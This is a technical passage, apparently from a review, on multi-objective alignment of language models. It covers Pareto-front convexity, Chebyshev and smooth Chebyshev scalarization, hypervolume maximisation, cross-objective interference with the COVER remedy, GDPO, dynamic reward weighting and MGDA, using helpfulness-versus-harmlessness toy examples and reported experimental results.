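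Hu and colleagues tested the prediction on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques in a robot arm. They trained linear networks with q = 1 on three of the seven torques, for which the condition fails, using 100,000 random choices of weights. The solutions gathered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks, and left a large central region empty. Two methods that balance the tasks' gradients during training each found a solution in that region, although Hu and colleagues don't recommend either method in general.

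The evidence is solid for linear networks at the two extremes of q, but Hu and colleagues call that setting restricted, and extending the result to language models is an inference. The risk seems greatest when developers freeze a model and train only a small set of added parameters, as Jiang and colleagues did in their test on summaries. However, Zhong and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training a 7-billion-parameter model through very small added matrices, of rank 4, worked about as well as training all of it. That comparison covers only how well the model performs, and a model can perform well at the points it reaches but still be unable to reach others.

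Hu and colleagues' remedy is again to choose at random. A system that stores two networks and picks one at random for each input has the average of their losses, which restores convexity however small the networks are. In the three-task example, picking one of the three specialists at random scores 0.375 on every task and so beats the balanced network. This requires storing several networks instead of one. Averaging the networks' parameters, as rewarded soups do, does not guarantee convexity.

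### The same answer every time

Many applications turn sampling off. With greedy decoding, the model writes the most probable token at each step, so it always gives the same response to the same prompt. It can't flip a coin between responses, so on a single prompt C is back on the front as an unsupported point.

There can be good reasons to rule out randomness. Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Grand-Clément adds that randomising hands part of the decision to a random number generator, which is hard to explain to practitioners.

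Even so, a policy that never randomises can still average over repeated decisions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) that has the same shape as the toy example. An agent repeatedly chooses among three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always choosing the third is Pareto-optimal among policies that never change their action. But alternating between the first two dominates it if each step's reward counts more than half as much as the previous step's.

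Prompts can play the same role as time steps. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, each with the toy's three responses. A deterministic policy that gives C on two prompts would score higher on both objectives by giving A on one and B on the other, because two Cs total (0.8, 0.8) while A and B total (1, 1). An undominated policy therefore uses C at most once, and its average scores lie within about 0.001 per objective of the straight front that randomising would allow. Real prompts also differ in how much harmlessness is lost for a given gain in helpfulness, so raising the weight on helpfulness would switch them from refusals to answers a few at a time. Deterministic decoding brings back the dent in each prompt's front, but the dent almost disappears in averages over a large test set.

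Greedy decoding of a trained policy also doesn't always choose the response with the highest weighted sum, because the policy's probabilities depend on the reference policy too. In the toy example with equal weights and a beta of 0.5, C becomes the most probable response if the reference policy gave it more than e^(0.1/0.5), or 1.22, times the probability of each of A and B. At a beta of 0.1, it would need more than 2.7 times their probability. A model can therefore produce the compromise even when the weighted sum ranks it last, if the reference policy made it probable enough.

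### Training that stops short

Zhong and colleagues' first assumption, that training reaches the maximum, is a strong one for a large network. Suppose the reference policy in the toy example gives C nearly every time. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by scoring responses the policy samples, so it will rarely score A or B and may take a very long time to shift the policy toward them. If the developer stops early, the model with equal weights will still be at about (0.4, 0.4), while models trained for one objective alone may have moved much further. On a plot, these results look the same as a non-convex front.

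A developer can use the coin flip to check a model without training or running anything new, because a mixture's expected scores are the averages of its parts' scores. If a mixture of two neighbouring models beats the model between them on every objective, something is wrong with the middle model or the comparison. Including the KL penalty in the scores rules out the harmless explanation that the middle model stayed closer to the reference policy. The remaining explanations are poor training and limited capacity. Longer training or a different starting point may fix poor training but can't fix limited capacity, since Hu and colleagues' result concerns the best solutions a network can represent, regardless of the training algorithm.

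This diagnosis follows from the theorem's assumptions, and it doesn't tell how often real training runs stop short in this way.

### Users who need every response to be good

The mixture of A and B scores well on average, but half of users get a full answer with no harmlessness and the other half get a refusal. Someone who needs at least a little of both qualities in every response would prefer C.

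To state the difference precisely, let u be a *utility function*, which turns a vector of scores into one number for how satisfied the user is. There are two ways to apply it to a policy:

- The utility of the expected scores, u(E[r(x, y)]), averages the scores first and then asks how good the average is.
- The expected utility of the scores, E[u(r(x, y))], asks how good each response is and then averages the answers.

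Hayes and colleagues call these criteria scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, and illustrate them with a commuter. A commuter with a flexible employer cares about the average travel time, because early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

For a weighted sum the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For other utilities they can disagree completely. Let u be the lower of the two scores, so that a response is only as good as its weaker quality:

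| Policy | Expected scores | Utility of the expected scores | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time, B half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The mixture wins on the first criterion but has no value on the second. For any concave utility, which rewards balance in this way, the expected utility is never higher than the utility of the expected scores. Average scores can therefore make a model that swings between extremes look better than it is, and they don't show the swings.

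The convexity argument does not help when users judge each response on its own. Mixtures make the set of expected scores convex, but these users care about the scores of single responses, and the set of those scores remains non-convex. Unlike limited capacity, this problem does not depend on the network or the training method, so it arises for any language model whose users have such preferences, even if training is perfect.

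The remedy is fairly simple when a model receives one reward for a complete response. Expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities, so u(r(x, y)) can serve as an ordinary single reward. In the toy example, the lower of the two scores is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. With a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.1, a model trained on this reward produces C 96% of the time. Hayes and colleagues warn that many reinforcement learning methods fail under this criterion when rewards arrive over many steps. A non-linear utility of the total reward is not the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards, so the best next action can depend on the rewards collected so far. A model that earns separate rewards over a long conversation would have this problem.

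Whether to score responses on average or individually depends on who is judging. A company that tracks complaints across a million conversations may reasonably care about averages, but a patient who asks one question about a medicine cares about the answer they get. The choice also affects Chebyshev scalarization, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), it selects the coin flip when applied to average scores and C when applied to each response.

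## What does Chebyshev scalarization add?

Chebyshev scalarization judges a solution by its worst objective instead of its total. It starts from an *ideal point* z = (z₁, …, zₙ), which holds the best achievable score on each objective taken separately. Usually no single solution reaches it. If a solution has scores J₁, …, Jₙ, the rule is to

minimise the largest of w₁(z₁ − J₁), …, wₙ(zₙ − Jₙ)

In the toy example the ideal point is (1, 1), since A is as helpful as possible and B as harmless as possible. Equal weights give these shortfalls:

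| Response | Weighted shortfall in helpfulness | Weighted shortfall in harmlessness | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, a refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, a cautious partial answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Chebyshev scalarization selects C, which no weighted sum selects, when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. It selects A above that range and B below it.

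### Why the shape of the front doesn't matter

A weighted sum moves a straight line towards the achievable points, and the line passes over a dent. Chebyshev scalarization moves a corner instead, which can reach into the dent. The points whose largest weighted shortfall is at most t are those that score at least z₁ − t/w₁ on helpfulness and at least z₂ − t/w₂ on harmlessness. They fill a right-angled region with its corner at the lower left. As t grows from zero, the corner moves away from the ideal point, in a direction set by the weights, until the region touches an achievable point.

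Chebyshev scalarization selects a given Pareto-optimal point p when each weight is proportional to 1/(zᵢ − pᵢ), where z is the ideal point. These weights make all of p's weighted shortfalls equal. Any solution with a smaller largest weighted shortfall would therefore beat p on every objective, which is impossible because p is Pareto-optimal. This argument works for a front of any shape, but it requires every shortfall of p to be positive, so *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) places the ideal point slightly beyond the best achievable scores.

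Chebyshev scalarization also uses the weights to set the proportions of the shortfalls, whereas a weighted sum uses them to set an exchange rate between objectives. Lin and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, all the weighted shortfalls are equal at the solution. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, the shortfall in helpfulness is then one third the size of the shortfall in harmlessness.

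This is useful even on a front without dents. A policy that gives A with probability p and B otherwise has average scores of (p, 1 − p), so its shortfalls are 1 − p and p. Setting the weighted shortfalls w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p equal gives p = w. A weight of 0.7 therefore produces the 70/30 mixture, which a weighted sum can reach only as one of many tied solutions. Because of this control, Qiu and colleagues favour Chebyshev scalarization for policies that randomise.

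### Weakly optimal solutions

The rule can return a dominated solution. A solution is *weakly* Pareto-optimal if no alternative beats it on every objective, but an alternative may still tie with it on one objective and beat it on another. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, one action scores (0.8, 0.7) and another (0.8, 0.2). If the ideal point is (0.9, 0.8) and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, both actions have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.09, on the first objective, so the rule ranks them equally. Choosing the worse action would lose 0.5 on the second objective with no gain on the first.

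If the solution is unique for the chosen weights, this can't happen. Otherwise the standard remedy is the *augmented* form, which adds a small multiple ρ of the total shortfall:

minimise maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ) + ρ · Σᵢ (zᵢ − Jᵢ)

With ρ = 0.01, the two actions score 0.092 and 0.097, so the better one wins. A dominated solution can never win under this form, because any solution that dominates it has a smaller total shortfall and a largest weighted shortfall that is no greater. But the added term is a plain sum, so a large ρ brings back the weakness of weighted sums. In the toy example, C loses once ρ exceeds 1.

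### Average scores or single responses

Applied to a policy's average scores, the rule selects the coin flip between A and B. Applied to each response, with the negative of its largest weighted shortfall as a reward, it selects C:

| Policy | Average scores | Largest shortfall of the averages | Average of the largest shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half the time, B half the time | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
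| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Zhong and colleagues use both versions in *Panacea*. They use the shortfalls of a policy's overall objectives in their general definition and in their proof that Chebyshev scalarization recovers the whole front. In their formula for reinforcement learning, they instead take the largest shortfall for each response and then average across responses. The proof does not apply to that formula, which would favour a policy off the front of average scores in the toy example.

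Chebyshev scalarization lets a developer who cares about average scores control the policy's position on the front, but it adds no new points, because mixtures have already filled the dents. When every response has to be acceptable, it can favor responses that no weighted sum ranks first. With equal weights, a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.1, a policy trained on the response-by-response Chebyshev reward gives C 79% of the time, compared with 15.5% under the weighted sum. This would look like a loss on a plot of average scores alone, so single responses have to be evaluated too.

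### The ideal point and the scales

Chebyshev scalarization is more sensitive than a weighted sum to how the scores are set up. Here are the largest weighted shortfalls in the toy example, still with equal weights, after three changes to the helpfulness scores or their ideal value:

| Change | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | C |
| Ideal helpfulness set to 2 instead of 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | A |
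| Helpfulness scores and ideal multiplied by 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 1 added to every helpfulness score, ideal unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | B |

Setting the ideal is difficult because nobody knows the highest score a reward model could give. Zhong and colleagues therefore consider Chebyshev scalarization less suitable for reinforcement learning than for DPO. DPO's loss cannot fall below zero, so they use zero as the ideal for every objective.

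A target loss of zero is convenient but often unattainable. If 30% of the comparisons for one objective go against the majority view, no model can get an average loss below about 0.61 on new comparisons. Noisy labels can therefore keep an objective's loss high however well the model does on it, so Chebyshev scalarization keeps prioritizing that objective at the expense of the others.

Rescaling the scores also distorts a weighted sum, but adding a constant to them does not. Scores fitted to comparisons may contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Zhong and colleagues prove that these constants don't change the policy trained on a weighted sum. Under Chebyshev scalarization with one fixed ideal point, they can change the winner, as the last row of the table shows. A separate ideal point for each prompt, such as the best score among several sampled responses, would shift by the same constant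 and cancel it.

### Smoothing the maximum

Chebyshev scalarization also makes training harder. Only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall supplies a gradient, so a small step can improve that objective, make another one the worst, and send the next step in a different direction. This zigzag occurs where the weighted shortfalls are equal, which is usually where the solution lies. According to Lin and colleagues, halving the error in the worst case for convex problems takes four times as many steps, compared with twice as many for a smooth function. This problem matters less when the rule serves as a reward for single responses, because reinforcement learning uses the reward's value, not its gradient. But such a reward still ignores any improvement in an objective that isn't the worst.

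Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

minimise μ · log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ) / μ)

The sum lies between its largest term and n times that term, so the smooth value exceeds the true maximum by at most μ log n. Every objective now contributes to the gradient, in proportion to exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)/μ). With weighted shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the worse objective gets 73% of the emphasis and the other gets 27%. Because every objective contributes, positive weights also guarantee a fully Pareto-optimal solution without an augmented term.

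A very small μ brings back the zigzag, and a very large one makes the rule behave like a weighted sum. In the toy example with equal weights, the rule picks C only if μ is below about 0.6. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a threshold exists for every front, and that any μ works on a convex front. In their tests, no single μ worked best on all five engineering design problems.

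They also trained networks on several tasks at once and compared the results with a separate network for each task. The figures are average relative changes in performance:

| Dataset | Equal-weight sum | Plain Chebyshev | Smooth Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (three tasks on indoor scenes) | +0.9% | −5.7% | +8.5% |
| Office-31 (images from three sources) | −0.6% | −0.7% | +1.5% |
| QM9 (eleven properties of molecules) | −146% | −252% | −58% |

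Plain Chebyshev scalarization did worse than the equal-weight sum every time, and the smooth form did better every time. The gap between the two forms is good evidence that the maximum is hard to optimise in neural networks. The goal was one balanced solution per dataset, so the experiments do not measure how much of the Pareto front each method can cover.

### Moving the emphasis during training

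Qiu and colleagues avoid the kink in another way. The largest of several numbers equals the largest weighted average of them, so they introduce a second set of weights q, which also sum to one, and solve

minimise over policies, maximise over q: Σᵢ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)

Training alternates between a policy step and a q step. The policy step optimizes an ordinary weighted sum, with weights proportional to qᵢwᵢ. The q step uses *mirror ascent*, a form of gradient ascent that keeps the qᵢ positive and summing to one. It usually multiplies each qᵢ by exp(η · wᵢ(zᵢ − Jᵢ)), where η is the step size, and then rescales them. If a model always gives A, the weighted shortfalls are 0 and 0.5, and one step with η = 1 moves q from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.38, 0.62). The next policy step therefore puts more weight on harmlessness.

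Their algorithm also estimates the ideal point by training an extra policy for each objective alone. They prove that the algorithm comes within ε of the best value after a number of episodes roughly proportional to 1/ε². A second version explores the environment before anyone has chosen weights, and can then compute a policy for any weights without exploring again. The guarantees cover policies that may randomise, in environments with finitely many states and actions. For a large language model, training one extra policy per objective would take considerable compute.

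The reformulation shows that the two rules differ little when applied to average scores. When the achievable scores form a convex set, the Chebyshev solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum whose weights are the final values of qᵢwᵢ. In that case, Chebyshev scalarization is a way to find those weights and to choose among solutions that tie on the weighted sum.

### Maximising hypervolume directly

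*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) introduces HaM, a method that doesn't use weights. It trains several policies together to maximize the hypervolume of the whole set. A policy adds hypervolume only by dominating points that the others don't, so training pushes the policies towards higher rewards and away from each other.

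Suppose HaM had to place two policies on the straight front between A and B, with the reference point at (0, 0). The best positions are one third and two thirds of the way along, which give a hypervolume of 1/3, compared with 1/4 if both policies sat in the middle. Maximizing hypervolume does not require a convex front. Among the three single responses, only C has a nonzero hypervolume from that reference point, 0.16, because A and B each score zero on one objective.

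Computing the hypervolume of K policies exactly means adding and subtracting the overlaps of every subset of them, which is 31 subsets for five policies but more than a million for twenty. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an estimate that takes less computation, which averages a worst-case score, much like Chebyshev's, over random directions, but they used so few policies that they didn't need it. To save memory, the policies share one network and have separate output layers. Users choose one of the trained policies and cannot ask for a trade-off between two of them.

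HaM scores its policies on existing responses, rather than by the average reward of the responses they generate. For each objective, it averages the reward times the log-probability that the policy gives to the response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five HaM policies with five models trained on weighted sums of the same quantities, using networks of 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters and four combinations of objectives such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. HaM's front dominated the weighted-sum front in eight of twelve comparisons.

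This doesn't show that the weighted sums missed points in a dent. The logarithm is concave, so a mixture of two policies scores at least as well on HaM's measures as the two do on average, and the front of a flexible enough network would have no dents. Mukherjee and colleagues offer a different explanation, that separately trained models can end up alike. Their plots also have one point for each pairing of a policy with a cluster of prompts, so an easy cluster can push a front outwards.

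### Results with language models

Zhong and colleagues directly compared the weighted sum with Chebyshev scalarization. They used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models on the BeaverTails comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the other.

| Starting model | Measure | Weighted sum | Chebyshev |
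|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 1 | Unevenness of spacing (lower is better) | 2.51 | 3.25 |
| Llama 2 | Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.337 | 0.334 |
| Llama 2 | Unevenness of spacing (lower is better) | 3.12 | 3.71 |

Chebyshev scalarization scored less than 2% lower on hypervolume on both models, and its solutions were less evenly spaced. The figures have no error bars, so the differences in hypervolume may be noise. The results don't show the better control that the theory predicts.

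*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compared a wider range of rules. Williams used judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train a separate preference model for each of twelve principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy. He then combined each response's scores into one reward, using rules that included a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, the median, a low quantile and the geometric mean. The minimum is Chebyshev scalarization with equal weights and the same ideal score for every principle. In comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, every resulting version of GPT-2-medium clearly beat a model trained with a single preference model, but the differences between the rules were "indistinguishable from noise".

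Convexity is a reasonable explanation for the result in *Panacea*, which applied Chebyshev scalarization to average losses. With a sufficiently flexible model, the front for average losses has no dents, so Chebyshev scalarization and weighted sums should trace the same front. Slow optimisation of the maximum could explain a small deficit for Chebyshev. However, similar hypervolumes don't prove that a front is convex, since filling a shallow dent would add little hypervolume.

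Convexity can't explain Williams's result, because he applied the rules to single responses, where the Pareto front still has dents. Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, so they may have agreed often enough that every rule favoured much the same responses. GPT-4-Turbo also gave only one overall verdict on each pair, so the test couldn't show whether the minimum produced more balanced responses than the weighted sum. And GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, may have been too weak to learn different behaviour from different rewards. A better test would count how many responses reach an acceptable level on every principle.

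### Fronts with gaps

Training may not find a point even if it is reachable in theory. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of planning problems in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. One of their methods trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input and uses smooth Chebyshev scalarization as its reward. They test the policy without randomness, so mixtures can't fill the dents in the Pareto front. The ideal point is the best score seen so far on each objective, so it moves whenever a new best appears, and this can unsettle training.

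This policy reached the full hypervolume of the true front on a problem with a smooth, convex front, but only 28% and 30% on two problems with non-convex, broken fronts. Those were still the best results of the four methods tested, although the 28% result varied widely between runs.

Besides the scalarization, the sparse rewards in both problems are a possible cause. In some cases, an objective gives no reward until production passes a threshold. In one of the problems, many of the policy's allocations received no reward on one objective. Jiang, Wang and colleagues suggest that such a policy may allocate resources to a demand without reaching its threshold, when it should allocate either more or none. The best allocation can also jump as the weights change, and a network that receives smoothly varying weights has trouble reproducing the jump.

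## Does adjusting the weights or gradients during training help?

Training on a fixed weighted sum can move a model toward the wrong policy even when the policy that maximizes the sum is exactly what the developer wants. Suppose a model answers maths problems in three ways, and the sum weights accuracy, conciseness and clarity equally.

| Response | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Weighted sum | Probability at the start |
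|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, muddled and correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Short, tidy and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 39% |
| Short, tidy and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The short, correct answer dominates the others, so it wins under any positive weights. An idealised training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η · s), where s is its weighted sum and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. (This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference and a beta of 1/η.) Repeating the step gives:

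| Sum of step sizes so far | Accuracy | Conciseness and clarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 40% |
| 3 | 39% | 65% |
| 6 | 28% | 85% |
| 12 | 59% | 99% |
| 18 | 91% | 100% |

Accuracy falls by more than half before it recovers, because tidy wrong answers replace muddled correct ones long before the best answer becomes common. A developer who stops training early gets a less accurate model than the original. A real run may never recover, because it learns only from responses the model samples. When the model samples eight responses per problem, 92% of these groups contain no short, correct answer at the start of training.

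### When does an objective improve?

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, use the term *cross-objective interference* for training on a combined score that improves some objectives while others get worse. They show that for a small step, the average reward on objective m changes as follows:

change in E[r_m] ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s)

Cov is the covariance over the policy's responses, averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on objective m. At the start of the example, it is −0.077 for accuracy and 0.082 for each of the other two objectives, so accuracy falls and the others rise.

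When s is a weighted sum, Cov(r_m, s) equals the sum of wⱼ · Cov(r_m, rⱼ) over all objectives j. An objective with a positive weight can therefore still fall if it is negatively correlated with other objectives and their terms in the sum outweigh its own. The covariance depends on the current policy, so its sign can change during training.

### How common is interference?

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards: fixed equal weights, a Lagrangian method that enforces minimum scores, smooth Chebyshev scalarization, dynamic reward weighting and PAMA. The other four combine gradients: MGDA and three methods from multi-task learning (GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO). They tested the methods on nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but ran the full comparison only on small ones.

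Most of the evidence comes from MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A run showed interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs on three small models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs were on two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used fixed weights on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Among larger models, accuracy still fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, but Qwen3-8B-Base improved on all three objectives.

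Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Averaged over three runs, accuracy ended at 0.535 after falling 0.059 from its peak. With three equally weighted objectives, it ended at 0.359 after falling 0.141. Most of the 0.141 fall therefore came from training on the objectives together.

Training may still have raised the weighted sum despite the lost accuracy, because the model with three objectives scored 0.99 on clarity and 0.97 on conciseness, which together hold two thirds of the weight. A response earns the conciseness reward only if it is shorter than the average response so far, so the threshold drops as responses get shorter. When trained on that reward alone, the model wrote answers of about two tokens. This constant pressure to shorten responses probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

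The covariance condition has a mixed record as a warning sign. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04, while the model followed more instructions. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang note that the condition covers only a single step. It also assumes an ideal step in which each prompt's probabilities change separately, whereas a real update for one problem changes the answers to others.

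The paper also analyzes when training can stall, to explain why models differ. Training is more likely to stall when a model gives the best response little probability, as in the example above. Checking the full condition for stalling takes too much computation for a large model, so developers can't yet use it to predict which models will have trouble.

### COVER: raising a weight when the covariance is low

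COVER, Lu and Jiang's remedy, starts with a weighted sum and monitors each objective. It measures the covariance between the objective's reward and how strongly the update encourages each response. If the running average of this covariance is below a target, COVER multiplies the objective's weight by

exp(learning rate × shortfall from the target)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the weight grows by 1% per step. COVER never lowers a weight, although an objective's share of the total shrinks when other weights grow. These are the results for different accuracy targets on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base:

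| Target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness | Final share of weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 38% |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 46% |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 74% |

The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. Targets in that range made little difference. Higher targets could not be reached, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. In effect, it followed a schedule that moved weight towards accuracy, which improved accuracy but reduced conciseness. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that this is not a Pareto improvement.

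Lu and Jiang made a fairer comparison on IFEval by fixing the weights at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher than the fixed weights on instruction following (0.714 against 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). The timing of the weight changes may matter, but here it produced a different trade-off rather than a better one.

COVER works best against a slow decline. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the share of working programs fell by 0.090 with COVER, compared with 0.141 without it. COVER did not stop a collapse on news summaries, which shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content. When Lu and Jiang repeated the MATH-500 tests with GRPO, a more widely used training algorithm, COVER only matched fixed weights on all three small models.

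### Rewards with different spreads

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of responses to each prompt and adds up each response's rewards. It then subtracts the group's mean total from each response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. As in any weighted sum, the reward that varies more has more influence, even with equal weights.

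Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Consider four possible responses:

| Response | Correctness | Format | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Right, bad format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Wrong, good format | −3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 |
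| Wrong, bad format | −3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.22 |

The correctness reward has 36 times the variance of the format reward. Under GRPO, a correct answer adds 1.71 to the advantage and good format adds only 0.28. Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, gives both rewards the same influence by normalising each within the group before weighting and adding them. It then normalises the totals over the whole batch so that extra objectives don't enlarge the update.

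GDPO also separates some responses that GRPO scores the same. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both.

Across five runs training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, while keeping more answers short. Later papers have adopted it, including *APE* (2026) to improve image prompts and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to train a search agent.

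Equal influence is not always desirable. In the table, GDPO treats a wrong answer in good format the same as a right answer in bad format, which few developers would want. Developers can change the weights, but Liu and colleagues found that training may still favour the easier objective. They tested this on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. A conditional reward, which counts the easier objective only when the harder one reaches a threshold, worked better.

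### Dynamic reward weighting

Easy objectives often stop improving early but keep the same weight. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two ways to shift training towards objectives with more room to improve.

When the user has specified weights, their method multiplies the weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

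where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the front found so far. The factor is 0.5 if the model adds nothing, and approaches 2 for a large addition. It is the same for every response and every objective, so it changes the strength of the update and leaves the balance between objectives alone.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for accuracy, short answers and clarity, using three reinforcement learning algorithms and three sets of weights. Averaged over the fronts, their method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. One of those four used GRPO, where the factor should have no effect because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. That win is probably noise, which makes small differences in the other comparisons less convincing.

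Their other method needs no weights from the user. It uses the gradients to estimate the overall benefit of learning each objective, and shifts the weights accordingly. In their tests it produced better Pareto fronts than three fixed settings. But when Lu and Jiang tried dynamic weighting on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it reached a final accuracy of 0.361, compared with 0.359 for fixed weights.

Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights partly on the grounds that a weighted sum cannot reach dents in the Pareto front. They note that a network's parameters affect its scores in a highly non-convex way. This non-convexity makes training hard, but it does not by itself create a dent in the front, because mixtures of policies can still fill one. The case for changing the weights depends more on how training proceeds than on the shape of the front.

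### MGDA: a step that helps every objective

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the objectives' gradients to choose new weights for the objectives at every step. An objective's gradient points in the direction in parameter space that increases the objective fastest. For a small step, the change in the objective is proportional to the dot product of its gradient and the step.

Take a model with only two parameters. The gradient of helpfulness is (5, −3) and that of harmlessness is (0, 2). Equal weights give the average, (2.5, −0.5). MGDA instead looks at all the weighted averages of the two gradients, which form the line segment between them, and picks the point closest to the origin. Here that point is

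0.2 · (5, −3) + 0.8 · (0, 2) = (1, 1)

| Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (2.5, −0.5) | 14 | −1 |
| MGDA, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The line from the origin to the closest point meets the segment at a right angle, so both gradients have the same dot product with the step, and both objectives improve equally. If the closest point is an end of the segment, the step follows that gradient alone and the other objective improves at least as much. In this example, the step loses most of the gain in helpfulness.

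Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that small gradients have a large influence on MGDA. If harmlessness is nearly as good as it can get and its gradient shrinks to (0, 0.2), MGDA puts 98% of the weight on harmlessness. Each objective then improves by only 0.03, even though helpfulness could still improve a lot.

The guarantee also assumes exact gradients and small steps, but real training estimates gradients from a few samples. In one of Lu and Jiang's runs, MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. They also found that the objectives' gradients seldom pointed in opposing directions, and removing such conflicts can't do much about interference that arises without them.

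### Where MGDA stops

If the closest point is the origin, no small step improves every objective, and the policy is called *Pareto-stationary*. For example, the gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 0) sum to zero when weighted by 1/3 and 2/3.

Every Pareto-optimal solution in the interior of parameter space is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal. For example, a model that almost always gives the same bad response has gradients close to zero on every objective, because it hardly ever samples anything better. It is therefore nearly stationary but could still be far from the front. Ordinary training on a weighted sum also stops at Pareto-stationary points, where a weighted average of the gradients is zero, so proving that a method converges to such a point gives no stronger guarantee than the weighted sum already has.

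MGDA returns one policy and doesn't let the developer choose its trade-off between objectives. The result depends on the starting point and the path of training. A developer who wants to choose among trade-offs needs a version that accepts weights, and usually a separate training run for each setting.

### Versions for language models

MGDA takes a lot of computation for a language model. With n objectives and d parameters, it needs n full gradients and the dot products between them, which takes on the order of n²d operations. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reduces the computation for choosing the weights to order n with a method called PAMA. Updating the network still involves all d parameters.

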